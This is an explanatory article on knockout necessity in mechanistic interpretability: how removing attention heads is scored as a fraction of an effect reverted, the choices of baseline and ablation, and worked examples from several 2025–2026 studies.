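# Knockout necessity for attention heads: the fraction of an effect that removing a head reverts

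## How a head is knocked out and how the fraction reverted is calculated

Knockout necessity is a measure used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that studies what the internal parts of a trained neural network compute. It applies to attention heads, small units of which a language model has from a few dozen to several thousand. A researcher removes the output of one head, or of a few heads together, while the model processes a prompt, then divides the resulting drop in some behaviour by the size of that behaviour in the intact model. A head whose removal eliminates a third of the effect scores 0.33.

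Papers use different names for the fraction reverted, N. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) reports the share of the margin that a knockout destroys. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (Floro and Benedetto, 2026) reports a percent change after knockout. Elsewhere, the same kind of number is called a "core share". "Ablation" is another word for knockout.

### The residual stream, the head's output and the margin

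A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, at each token's position. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, each vector has 768 entries.

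Attention heads carry information from one position to another. For each position a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, and its output is a weighted average of vectors from those places. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of the method, give the standard formula:

head = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V are matrices (queries, keys and values) that the head computes from the residual stream, d is the length of a query or key, and softmax is a function that turns any set of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The layer then lays the outputs of its heads end to end and multiplies the result by one large matrix, the output projection W:

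layer output = [head₁, head₂, …, head₁₂] W = head₁W₁ + head₂W₂ + … + head₁₂W₁₂

The second equality holds because the projection is linear. W₁ is the block of rows of W that multiplies the first head's entries. So "a head's output" can mean the short vector before the projection (64 entries in GPT-2 small) or the full-width vector after it, headᵢWᵢ, which the head adds to the residual stream. Zeroing either removes the same contribution.

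Zeroing 64 entries of the layer's finished output doesn't remove a single head, because the projection has already mixed all the heads into every entry. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its effect on the results for GPT-2 small on a simple word-copying task. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects from the faulty and correct knockouts correlated at r = 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Everything below assumes the correct knockout.

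After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the current position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The margin is the logit of the answer of interest minus that of its competitor. This difference equals the log-odds between the two answers when all other tokens are excluded (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*). With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At a margin of 0 nats the two answers are equally likely, 1 nat means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and 2 nats means about 7.4 to 1.

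When a token has many competitors, the researcher has to pool them. Saha Roy studies a model that picks diagnosis codes for hospital discharge summaries from a list of 5,651, writing each code one character at a time. His margin is the chosen token's logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the competing logits. This equals the log-odds of the chosen token against all its competitors combined. For the first letter of a code, the median margin was 6.02 nats, or odds of roughly 400 to 1.

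### What the knockout does to the model

To knock out a head, the researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces the head's output with something else, and lets the downstream computation continue. The weights don't change, so the knockout affects only that run.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, compare knocking out a head to a genetic knockout experiment, in which biologists disable a gene and learn about its function from what changes in the organism. They made more than 50,000 such knockouts, one head at a time, and found that nearly all of the ability of small attention-only models to predict later tokens better than earlier ones seemed to come from one kind of head, which looks up what followed the current token the last time it occurred. They call the comparison loose. One difference is that a mouse bred without a gene develops without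 it, while a language model is trained with the head in place and loses it in the middle of a computation.

To knock out a head, a researcher replaces its output with zeros, an average of the head's outputs, or its output on a different prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) warns that even zero is an arbitrary value for the model. A researcher can also leave the head running and cut only part of its input. Floro and Benedetto do this with an attention-edge knockout, setting chosen attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax. The corresponding weights become zero, and the weights on the other positions increase to make up the difference.

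The experimenter also chooses whether removing a head can change where later heads attend. Olsson and colleagues allow this in their full ablation, where every later computation changes. In their pattern-preserving ablation, they run the model once and save all the attention weights, then run it again with the head zeroed and the saved weights forced back in, so that removing the head affects later heads only through the content they pass on. They preferred this method because, in a model made only of attention layers, the logits are (up to a rescaling) a sum of terms, and with the attention weights frozen, removing a head subtracts exactly the terms that contain it. Most language models also have feed-forward blocks between the attention layers, and because these are non-linear, the subtraction is no longer exact.

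### The formula and its two baselines

Let E be the baseline effect, the size of the behaviour in the intact model, and let E_knockout be the size of the same behaviour with the head removed. The fraction reverted is

N = (E − E_knockout) / E

which is the same as 1 − E_knockout/E. All the difficulty is in what counts as E, and there are two common answers.

One is to take the margin on a single prompt and measure it from zero. This is Saha Roy's choice: E is the margin by which the intact model favours the token it wrote. N = 1 then means that no preference is left, and between two answers the odds are even. (With pooled competitors, zero means that the chosen token is as probable as all of them together, so it may still be the likeliest single token.)

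The other baseline is a shift between two prompts that differ in only one respect. E is the margin on one prompt minus the margin on the other, and the knockout must be run on both, which makes four runs of the model. N = 1 means that no difference between the prompts is left, though the model may still strongly favor one answer if it does so equally on both. Floro and Benedetto use this baseline. They ask models to choose between two people for a task tied to some culture, such as a talk on Feng Shui, with "either could be chosen" as a third option. They compare prompts in which one of the two people belongs to that culture with prompts in which neither does. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, the presence of the matching person shifted the log-odds of the "either" option by 3.45 nats on average. Blocking the attention of three heads from that person to the cultural item reduced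 the shift by 23.5%, so N = 0.235. The shift is negative in their notation, but the sign cancels in the ratio.

A made-up case shows the arithmetic. A model has to choose between answers A and B, and the prompt may or may not contain a hint that the answer is A. Without the hint the margin for A is −0.5 nats, a slight lean towards B. With the hint it is 1.5. The hint shifts the answer by 2.0 nats, so E = 2.0. Now the researcher knocks out a head, call it head X, and runs both prompts again. The margins come out at −0.4 and 1.0, a shift of 1.4, and

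N = (2.0 − 1.4) / 2.0 = 0.30

The knockout reverts 30% of the hint's effect. The table also includes a second head, Y, whose removal lowers the margin for A by 1 nat on both prompts.

| | Margin with hint | Margin without hint | Shift | N, margin from zero (hinted prompt) | N, shift between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | – | – |
| Head X removed | 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.4 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
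| Head Y removed | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

Head Y pushes towards A whatever the prompt contains. It looks twice as necessary as head X when the effect is measured from zero, but removing it reverts none of the shift caused by the hint. Both numbers are correct, but the first is for the behaviour "answering A" and the second is for "being moved by the hint". A fraction reverted is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which behaviour is in the denominator.

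The fraction also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. The hint raises the probability of A from 0.38 to 0.82 in the intact model and from 0.40 to 0.73 without head X, so using probabilities instead of nats would give a fraction of 0.25 instead of 0.30 for the same knockout.

Real effects can be about this size. Li and colleagues gave the model Pythia-410M long strings of two symbols, changed the number of each, and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between two answer words. With one ordering of the symbols, the shift was 1.965 nats. Zeroing twelve heads at the last position of the prompt removed 65.5% of the shift, leaving about 0.68 nats.

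### What the values mean as arithmetic

N is 0 if the knockout leaves the effect unchanged and 1 if it removes the effect entirely. N is negative if the effect grows. For example, if the hint shifted the answer by 2.0 nats before the knockout and 2.3 nats after it, N would be −0.15. N is above 1 if the effect changes sign. If removing head X had left a shift of −0.4 nats, so that the hint moved the answer slightly towards B, N would be 1.2. The scores of separate heads need not add up to 1.

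All of these values occur in practice. For the first letter of a diagnosis code, removing the eight heads that Saha Roy ranked highest out of 1,600 gave an N of 0.62, and removing the top forty gave 1.24. Removing eight random heads gave 0.00, and removing his eight lowest-ranked heads gave −0.36. Floro and Benedetto also got negative values in a control where they blocked the attention from the person who does not belong to the culture. The effect in the four instruction-tuned models rose by 5 to 6%, an N of about −0.05.

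Some authors use absolute values in the score, which keeps it from exceeding one. Li and colleagues compute 1 − |E_knockout|/|E|, which equals N as long as the effect keeps its sign. But a knockout that takes an effect from 2.0 nats to −0.4 scores 0.8, the same as one that takes it to +0.4, so the score alone doesn't show whether the effect changed sign.

### Necessity as a matter of degree

In logic, a condition is necessary for a result if the result cannot occur without it, so a single counterexample disproves necessity. N instead measures necessity by degree. An N of 0.30 means that 70% of the effect survived the head's removal, so the head is not necessary in the logical sense. Even an N of 1 would not establish logical necessity, because it holds for one model, one set of prompts and one way of removing the head, and usually as an average or a median. Li and colleagues state that by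 "necessity" they mean only the outcome of their own ablation test.

Sufficiency needs a different experiment. Here the researcher copies the head's output into another run and checks whether the effect comes along with it. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) applies both tests to the same heads. For necessity it removes a head's output on a prompt that asks for a piece of information. For sufficiency it injects that output into a control prompt with the same context but a different question, and checks whether the retrieved answer becomes more probable anyway. (Usage varies. In an older scheme that Kadem and Zheng describe, "sufficiency" means that removing the supposedly unimportant heads does little harm, which is again a knockout test.)

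Heads can score differently on necessity and recovery. To measure recovery, Saha Roy transplanted the heads' outputs into the model's run on another patient's summary, where the context favoured a different code, and measured how much of the original choice came back, with 1 standing for what all 1,600 heads together restore. For the first letter of a code, the top eight heads scored 0.62 on necessity and 0.67 on recovery. For the later characters, the top eight scored 0.78 and 0.48. For choosing between two similar codes, removing the top three heads eliminated 0.26 of the margin, but transplanting their outputs restored only 0.05 of the choice.

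A necessity score also does not show what a head does. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes a head in a Qwen model whose removal damages answers to arithmetic problems. Restoring the head's activity while the model wrote the answer repaired all of the damage, but restoring it while the model processed the question repaired about 2%, which is evidence against the idea that the head holds the arithmetic operation during the question. The damage was not specific to arithmetic, since the knockout lowered exact-match accuracy by 0.092 on 120 arithmetic prompts and by as much as 0.100 on control prompts.

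### Three views of the measure

Researchers who use knockouts agree on most of this but interpret the results differently. Some take the fraction reverted as the head's share of the behaviour, so an N of 0.30 means the head contributes 30% of it. Others say a knockout measures the loss of the head's output together with the effect of whatever replaced it, which is why *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) treats a large effect from zeroing heads as evidence of necessity only under complete removal. A third approach, close to Huang's practice, is to report the effect in nats instead of the fraction, alongside the effect of removing the same number of other heads from the same layers. Researchers disagree about whether other components compensate for the missing head, what a fraction above one means, and how far the fraction can be trusted when the baseline effect is small.

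## The view that the fraction reverted measures what a head contributes

The case for treating N as a head's share of the behaviour comes mostly from what researchers have done with the scores.

### What dividing by the baseline achieves

A loss of 3 nats is 10% of a 30-nat margin but about 86% of a 3.5-nat margin. Dividing the loss by the baseline margin gives the fraction of the behaviour that disappears when these heads are removed, which measures how much the behaviour depends on them.

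It also removes differences of scale. If one model's logits are all twice as large as another's, its margins and every drop in them are twice as large too, but the factor cancels in N:

(2E − 2E_knockout) / 2E = (E − E_knockout) / E

Real models never differ by such a clean factor, but their margins on the same task can differ severalfold. A comparison in nats may then mostly show which model has the larger margins. The same problem arises when comparing one model across several tasks.

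Li and colleagues rely on this fraction when they search for heads. Their strings of 200 symbols come in four orders. Raising the count of one symbol from 50 to 150 shifts the model's answer by 0.24 nats in one order and by 3.18 nats in another. They wanted small sets of heads that pass two tests. Zeroing the set should remove the shift, and replacing the set's outputs with their average from prompts with the opposite counts should reproduce it. No single pass mark in nats would suit shifts of such different sizes, but dividing both results by the original shift let them use the same pass marks for every order, 0.85 for removal and 0.70 for recovery.

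With one symbol placed first, a single head removed 0.91 of the shift and recovered 0.97. With the other symbol first, the search used all twelve heads it was allowed and still removed only 0.66. Three heads were enough when the symbols alternated, and about seven when the order was random. Randomly chosen heads from the same layers removed between 0.02 and 0.07. Measured in nats, however, the single head removed only about 0.2, while the twelve removed about 1.3. The twelve heads therefore changed the output more, even though the single head accounted for a larger fraction of the shift that Li and colleagues set out to explain.

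### Choosing a diagnosis code

Saha Roy takes the pairing of necessity with recovery furthest. He studies 100 reasoning traces from Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model with 40 layers of 40 heads, on 94 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. The prompt lists every code with its description, which takes about 105,000 tokens, and then gives the summary. The first letter of a code such as N18.9 stands for its "chapter", a broad clinical area, and the margin compares that letter with the other first letters on the list. He scores the later characters the same way. He also scores what he calls the contrastive decision, the character where a code first differs from a similar one named earlier in the reasoning (the 9 in N18.9 after N18.1).

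The model was usually wrong, since 1,838 of the 2,064 chapter letters in the study begin codes that are not in the reference answers. A high N therefore means that the heads matter to the model's choice, but it does not show whether they help the model choose well.

Saha Roy knocks out heads by mean ablation. He averages each head's output over every position of the prompt and the reasoning, then replaces the head's output with that average at the one position where the model chooses the letter. This removes any information the head had gathered for the choice but still adds its typical vector to the residual stream. Zeroing the output would remove that vector too and push the model into states it doesn't normally reach. Because he intervenes at a single position, the head's earlier effects on how the model processed the summary remain, and the score covers only the head's part in writing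 the letter.

To choose which heads to remove together, he first ranks them by how many nats the margin falls when each one is removed. He measures this exactly for about 48 candidates at each chapter decision and estimates it from gradients for the rest. Some of the 1,600 heads would rank at the top even if none did anything in particular, so he runs the same procedure at 20 random positions per trace in ordinary prose, where the model has no decision to make, with a random letter as the supposed answer. There, 309 heads still come out as reliably supporting the letter and 282 as reliably opposing it, because some heads sharpen or flatten the whole distribution over letters wherever they act, which changes any margin. He therefore subtracts each head's average effect at these random positions from its average effect at real decisions, and ranks the heads by the difference. When he tests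 one half of the random positions against the other in the same way, no head stands out.

The subtraction affects only which heads go into a set. The set's N is the share of the margin that disappears when its heads are removed, including any generic effect of those heads. Saha Roy averages this share over the decisions in each trace and reports the median over traces, because the ratio is unstable in the few traces where the intact margin is close to zero.

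The other patient's summary in which he measures recovery favours a different chapter by a median of 8.7 nats. Along with the heads' outputs he inserts the input token from the first summary, and he computes

recovery = (margin with the set inserted − margin with nothing inserted) / (margin with all heads inserted − margin with nothing inserted)

Inserting all 1,600 heads does bring back the original margin. The table gives the results for the chapter decision.

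| Heads in the set | N, top-ranked | N, random | N, bottom-ranked | Recovery, top-ranked | Recovery, random | Recovery, bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.00 | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.00 | −0.36 | 0.67 | 0.00 | −0.28 |
| 40 | 1.24 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 0.09 | 1.57 | 0.96 | 0.09 | −0.33 |

These numbers support the view well for the small sets. The top eight heads, half a percent of the total, score about the same on both tests, and eight random heads score nothing on either. The top eight have higher removal scores than random heads on 95 of the 100 traces. Comparisons between decisions also look sensible. The median margin is 6.02 nats for the chapter, 2.76 for the later characters and 3.38 for the contrastive decision, but the shares accounted for by each decision's top eight heads are broadly similar, at 0.62,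 0.78 and 0.63.

The bottom row is harder to reconcile with this view. Removing the 100 heads at the bottom of the ranking destroys 1.57 of the margin, almost exactly as much as removing the 100 at the top. Judged by necessity alone, the two sets would contribute equally. But the top 100 recover 0.96 of the choice in the other patient's summary, while the bottom 100 push the model further away from it. Saha Roy attributes this to a bottom set of this size including heads with large generic effects, which his subtraction moves down the ranking. N cannot separate heads that carry the choice from heads the model needs to make any choice, so for large sets, telling them apart depends mostly on the recovery score.

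Recovery also varies less than necessity. Across the middle 80% of traces, the necessity of the top eight heads ranges from 0.30 to 1.79, and their recovery from 0.56 to 0.74.

Because he ranked and tested the heads on the same traces, Saha Roy checked whether the ranking depended on the particular patients. He randomly split the patients in half 200 times and ranked the heads separately on each half. The two rankings typically shared seven of the top eight chapter heads and 38 of the top forty. In a second reasoning model, QwQ-32B, a different set of top forty heads recovered 0.90 of the chapter decision.

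He then examined what some of these heads attend to by dividing the effect of blocking a head's attention to chosen tokens by the effect of removing the head. For head 11 in layer 30, blocking attention to earlier mentions of the similar code removed the head's whole effect on the contrastive decision, with a median fraction of 1.00. Blocking the same number of tokens in mentions of other codes removed none of it. For two heads that attend to the list entries of the chosen chapter, blocking attention to those entries gave fractions of 0.70 and 0.33. Used this way, the fraction shows fairly precisely which connection a head's influence runs through.

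### Cultural binding in eight models

Floro and Benedetto use the fraction to compare models on what they call cultural binding, the association of a cultural item with the identity it belongs to. They built 847 pairs of prompts from an existing set of questions about 66 cultural items. The prompts in a pair are identical except that one includes a person from the related culture and the other has a second unrelated person in that place. They randomly assign the related person to option (a) or (b), so a model's bias toward (a) averages out. Option (c) is always "Either could be chosen", so a bias toward (c) raises the score on both prompts and cancels in the difference.

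They found candidate heads from attention patterns alone. For every head, they measured how strongly the tokens naming each person attend to the tokens naming the item, then trained a sparse classifier on these measurements to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. They kept the heads that the classifier selected in at least three of five rounds, which left two or three per model. They then tested these heads for a causal effect with the attention-edge knockout. This knockout removes only one kind of connection and leaves all other attention in the same heads intact, so N here is the share of the effect that runs through that kind of connection, and the heads' full share could be different.

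| Model | Shift, instruction-tuned (nats) | Change in the shift, instruction-tuned | Nats removed (approx.) | Change in the shift, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.45 | −23.5% | 0.81 | −9.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.95 | −13.2% | 0.26 | −13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | −16.4% | 0.16 | −14.5% |
| Nemo-12B | 0.91 | −12.3% | 0.11 | −17.4% |

The nats in the fourth column are calculated from the two columns before it. Measured in nats, the heads in Mistral-7B do seven times as much as those in Nemo-12B, but most of that gap is because Mistral's answers shift more in the first place. As a share of each model's own effect, the difference is about twofold. The base models, which have had no instruction tuning, are a stronger test of the method because Floro and Benedetto chose the heads without looking at those models. Removing the same heads reduced the effect in all four base models,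 though the effect was very small in nats. Floro and Benedetto take this as evidence that the mechanism forms in pre-training.

Two controls support the result. In the first, blocking the unrelated person's attention slightly strengthened the effect in the instruction-tuned models. Among the base models, the change was statistically significant only for Gemma, where the effect also strengthened. In the second, they blocked the related person's attention to the item in the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, with 100 draws for each instruction-tuned model. The average change stayed within 0.2% of zero with a standard deviation of at most 1%, and none of the 400 draws matched the effect of the identified heads. Some of the random heads may attend little to the item, which would leave little to block. The first control is less open to that objection because it uses the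 identified heads.

Floro and Benedetto also strengthened the connection instead of removing it, multiplying its contribution to the head's output by a factor α, where 0 is the knockout and 1 the normal model. If the connection supplied a fixed share of the effect, doubling it should add as much as removing it takes away. In the four models with the most regular response, removal reduced the effect by 12 to 23%, so doubling should add 12 to 23% and tripling twice that. Instead, the effect grew by only 5 to 11% at two to three times normal strength. In Llama the effect dropped substantially at three times normal strength, and in the instruction-tuned version it fell below its normal level. So the knockout identifies connections that matter, but the share it gives does not predict how strengthening them changes the effect.

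### Eight heads against a whole band of layers

The denominator can also be the effect of a larger knockout. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) ask models for advice on social situations in a named country and add a false claim about local custom, such as that hosts in Indonesia open presents immediately. They measure the percentage of answers that agree with the documented custom. Llama-3.1-8B agrees in 58.8% of cases without the claim and 18.0% with it. When they block attention to the claim in all layers, from every position after the user's message, agreement returns to 58.0%. For Gemma-3-12B the three figures are 68.0%, 14.2% and 66.5%. In the terms used here, the full block has an N of 0.98 in Llama and 0.97 in Gemma.

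They then apply the block to fewer layers. In layers 12–15 of Llama's 32, it has 73% of the effect of the full block, and in layers 18–23 of Gemma's 48 it has 86%. Applying it to later bands of layers has no effect, and neither does blocking the country or an equally long stretch of the situation text. Finally, they block only the eight heads in the band that had the largest effect on 200 separate development cases. In Llama, blocking these eight heads out of 128 raises agreement by 28.5 percentage points, compared with 29.0 for the whole band. In Gemma, blocking eight heads raises it by only 9.2 points, compared with about 45 for the whole band.

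So the eight heads have 98% of the band's effect in Llama and about a fifth of it in Gemma. Arif and colleagues conclude that the route is narrow in Llama and more distributed in Gemma. Ratios suit this comparison because the two bands' effects differ so much in points. But Llama's eight heads have only 71% of the full block's effect, so a reader who saw "98%" without its denominator would think the route more complete than it is. The Gemma result also doesn't show how many heads would be enough, since eight was the number the researchers tried.

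### What the authors claim for the scores

Saha Roy uses the strongest language of the four. He writes that on essentially every summary, a small set of heads is "necessary and sufficient for the choice". Both words apply to the set as a whole, with the rest of the model running. When he did the reverse, keeping only the top heads and replacing all the others with their averages, the margin fell to about −0.6 times its original value, regardless of how many top heads he kept, up to 100. The set is necessary, in his phrase, "on top of a broad base". He doesn't treat the scores as shares to be added up either. Removing forty heads is enough to reverse the chapter decision, but when he sums the effects of removing heads one at a time, it takes 92 heads to reach 80% of the total.

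Floro and Benedetto say that their heads "contribute causally" to cultural binding, a modest claim consistent with reductions that leave 77 to 91% of the effect intact. They don't say that the heads store cultural knowledge. The models respond three to six times as strongly when asked directly which identity goes with an item as when they have to choose a person, and Floro and Benedetto infer that the weak point is how the models use the knowledge. Arif and colleagues claim that the stated custom reaches the answer through the middle layers, and that these layers are the same whether the custom is true or false.

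Li and colleagues interpret their results the most narrowly. They use "sufficiency" and "necessity" only for the outcomes of their own tests, and do not claim to have found an isolated circuit. They point out that a high removal score may reflect disruption instead of the loss of a specific contribution. A high recovery score does not prove that the heads could produce the effect alone, because every other component was running during the measurement. They also treat each score as specific to the model, the prompts, the pair of answer words, the position of the intervention and the source of the replacement values.

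Their own results show why the prompts belong on that list. When they tested eight heads selected for one order of the symbols on another order, recovery ranged from 0.89 down to −0.84, which is worse than no intervention. But removing eight heads chosen only on symbolic yes/no prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on a task in ordinary English, where the model had to judge which of two states more reports supported. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points. A head's contribution in one setting may or may not carry over to another, so it has to be tested in each.

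Li and colleagues also distinguish a head's direct contribution from its knockout score. The direct contribution is the part of the margin that comes straight from the vector the head adds to the residual stream, and they use it to shortlist heads. They don't assume that the sum of these contributions equals the effect of removing the heads, because later computation may not respond linearly.

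## The view that a knockout also measures what replaces the head's output

After a knockout, the later layers still read the residual stream, and a vector of zeros is an input to them like any other vector. People who hold this view accept how N is calculated but doubt that the whole drop comes from losing the head's output, since part of it may come from the replacement.

### Zero and mean ablation

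*Thinking Sparks!* offers a simple way to see how these two procedures differ. Let a(x) be the vector that a head writes on prompt x. Then

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

where μ is the head's average output over some reference set of prompts and δ(x) is its deviation on this particular prompt. Zero ablation removes both terms. Mean ablation removes only δ(x) and leaves μ where it was.

Later layers may depend on a head's average output much as they depend on a bias, a constant that a layer adds whatever the prompt. That average was always in their input during training. If a head writes nearly the same vector every time, zeroing it can severely impair the model, while mean ablation changes almost nothing. The model would then depend on the head to function, even though the head's output carried almost no information about the prompt.

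In the made-up example of the hint, removing head X lowered the margin for answer A by 0.5 nats on the prompt with the hint and raised it by 0.1 nats on the prompt without it. If this was zero ablation and the rest of the model responds linearly, a single number can represent the head's output, +0.5 with the hint and −0.1 without it. The table shows the effect of replacing that output with constants other than zero.

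| What replaces head X's output | Value inserted | Margin with hint | Margin without hint | N, margin from zero (hinted prompt) | N, shift between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact model) | – | 1.5 | −0.5 | – | – |
| Zero | 0 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Average over both kinds of prompt | 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Average over prompts without the hint | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
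| Average over prompts with the hint | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The last column doesn't change because the researcher inserts the same constant on both prompts, so it adds equally to both margins and cancels in the difference. If the margin is measured from zero, the constant doesn't cancel, and the same head scores anything from 0.00 to 0.40. It scores 0.00 when the average comes from hinted prompts, because those prompts all contain the hint and their average includes the head's response to it.

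The last column would vary somewhat in real models, because they are not linear. Still, the choice of constant should matter less in a study that compares two prompts, such as Li, Khargonekar and Shen's work on symbol counts, than in one that measures a single margin.

### What goes into the average

Two researchers who both report "mean ablation" may have inserted quite different vectors. Saha Roy averages over all positions of a single case and inserts the result at only one of them.

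*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also averages within one prompt, but inserts the result at every position. The researchers showed three vision-language models a picture of, say, three waterlilies and asked them to describe the four waterlilies in it. The models often repeated the wrong number. The researchers looked for heads whose removal made a model report the true count, and knocked out the best three or ten together. The share of answers that repeated the prompt's number fell from 42.6% to 1.4% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 56.5% to 3.2% in Qwen2-VL, and from 64.1% to 10.2% in Janus-Pro. Those are N values of 0.97, 0.94 and 0.84, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for random heads from the same layers.

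The paper describes this procedure as removing token-specific information while keeping the head's overall level of activation. It keeps that level only roughly, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when added, so their average is usually shorter than the individual vectors. Some token-specific information also remains. If a head copies the word "four" at one position out of fifty, the average contains a fiftieth of that signal, and the knockout writes it at all fifty positions. With scores this high, the remaining signal evidently had little effect, but it could be larger on a short prompt.

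Other researchers average the head's output over many prompts. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave Gemma-2-9B a list of sums whose answers were all one too high (1+1=3, 2+2=5) and then asked for 3+3. With enough examples, the model answers 7. They found six heads that supply the extra one, and for one of their knockouts they replaced each head's output with its average at the last equals sign over 100 ordinary sums. Ordinary sums don't call for an extra one, so the average cannot contain it. In the table above, this corresponds to averaging over prompts without the hint.

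A third choice is to average the head's output over the task's own prompts. Indirect object identification, a common test task for GPT-2 small, uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". The names vary between prompts, so averaging removes any particular name but keeps whatever the head writes on all such sentences, perhaps a signal that a name should come next. "Interpretability in the Wild", which introduced the task, averages over versions with random names instead. On this task the two averages seem to harm the model's performance about equally, judging by a comparison described below. They would differ on a task where every prompt has the same answer, because the average over the task's own prompts would then contain that answer.

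### Resample ablation

Resample ablation replaces the head's output with the output it produces on a second prompt. This has an advantage over zeros and averages, because the inserted vector is one the head actually produces. But the vector also carries information about the second prompt. If that prompt was about Alice and Tom, a head that passes on names now writes "Tom" into a sentence about Mary and John. The prediction changes both because John's name was removed and because Tom's was added, and a single score cannot separate the two effects.

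The researcher may draw the second prompt at random from the same task or construct it to match the first in everything except the feature under study. Ye and colleagues mainly used matched prompts. For each list of sums with an extra one, they took the heads' replacement outputs from the same sums with ordinary answers. The knockout then removes only what the heads do differently on the two lists and keeps what they do on both, such as helping with plain addition. This gives a cleaner measure of the heads' role in adding the extra one, but it does not test whether the model needs their shared contribution.

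Building a matched prompt also requires deciding which words to change and keeping the rest aligned token by token. For broad abilities, there may be no sensible matched prompt.

The score also depends on whether the researcher replaces the head's output on one prompt or both. In the hint example, giving head X its unhinted output on the hinted prompt lowers the margin there to 0.9. The intact margin on the unhinted prompt is −0.5, so the shift is 1.4 and N is 0.30. If the researcher also gives the head its hinted output on the unhinted prompt, the margin there rises to 0.1, the shift falls to 0.8, and N doubles to 0.60. In the second case, the head's output pushes each prompt's margin toward that of the other prompt, and N includes that push.

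### Attention-edge knockout

An attention-edge knockout also replaces something, though less visibly. Let w be the share of a head's attention that goes to the tokens the researcher wants to block, v the average of what the head reads from those tokens, and r the average of what it reads from all the others. The head's output is

wv + (1 − w)r

The block acts before the softmax, so the first term disappears, each remaining weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − w), and the output becomes r. The knockout therefore changes the output by w(r − v), replacing the content of the blocked tokens with more content from the other tokens the head attends to. Setting the same weights to zero after the softmax would instead give an output of (1 − w)r, with nothing replacing the removed term.

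How much this matters depends on where the rest of the attention goes. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the start-of-text marker that precedes every prompt, 0.3 to the hint and 0.1 to other words. Blocking the hint raises the marker's share to 0.86 and that of the other words to 0.14. This is probably harmless. Many heads give much of their attention to this marker, and Ye and colleagues cite a finding that it receives almost 80% of the attention in the largest Llama 3 model. A common interpretation is that a head attends to the marker when there is nothing relevant to retrieve. The blocked head would then output roughly what it would have without the hint in the prompt.

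Suppose the head gives 0.95 of its attention to the hint. Blocking that attention multiplies every other weight by 20, so the head's whole output then comes from words it had barely attended to and may be unlike anything it normally writes. The freed attention may also go to later words that already carry information from the hint through other heads. The head then recovers some of the blocked content, and the knockout understates its importance.

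### Outputs that the model never produces

The main objection to knockouts is that they can give later layers inputs outside the range seen in training. Those layers may then respond erratically, in which case part of the lost behaviour is damage from the procedure.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the harm into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information that the head carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the effect of information that the replacement brings in. A replacement can make the model treat the prompt as a different one, like the sentence in which Tom has displaced John, or it can be inconsistent with the other heads' outputs, so that later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training. Li and Janson want a knockout score to isolate deletion, because only deletion measures what the head was contributing.

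Some zero ablations do look like general breakdown. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for heads that particular skills depend on, and also found a few whose removal hurt nearly everything. Zeroing one such head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on general benchmarks. Without this head, the model often repeated one sentence from its own reasoning. When asked for various short programs, it returned the same prime-testing function every time.

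Bair and colleagues suggest that these heads support core functions that the model needs for any coherent answer. That may be right, but the result doesn't show whether the model fails because it lost information or because it lost a constant. Another of these heads, in the first layer, attends overwhelmingly to the start-of-text marker. Nothing comes before the marker, so its vector is the same on every prompt, and the output of a head that reads little else must always be close to its average. Zeroing this head lowered performance on code by 47 points. Mean ablation would presumably have lowered it very little, but this is a guess, because Bair and colleagues report mean ablation only for their mathematics heads.

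Mean ablation can cause damage too. In the waterlily experiment, knocking out the top three heads in Qwen2-VL made 67% of the wrong answers switch to the true count. With the top ten, only 3% switched. If the extra seven heads had contributed nothing, the result would have stayed about the same. Inserting enough averages can evidently disrupt a model, especially since half of those ten heads are in the first layer, which everything later depends on. A score that counted only how often the model stopped repeating the prompt's number might not have revealed this damage, because a broken model also stops repeating it.

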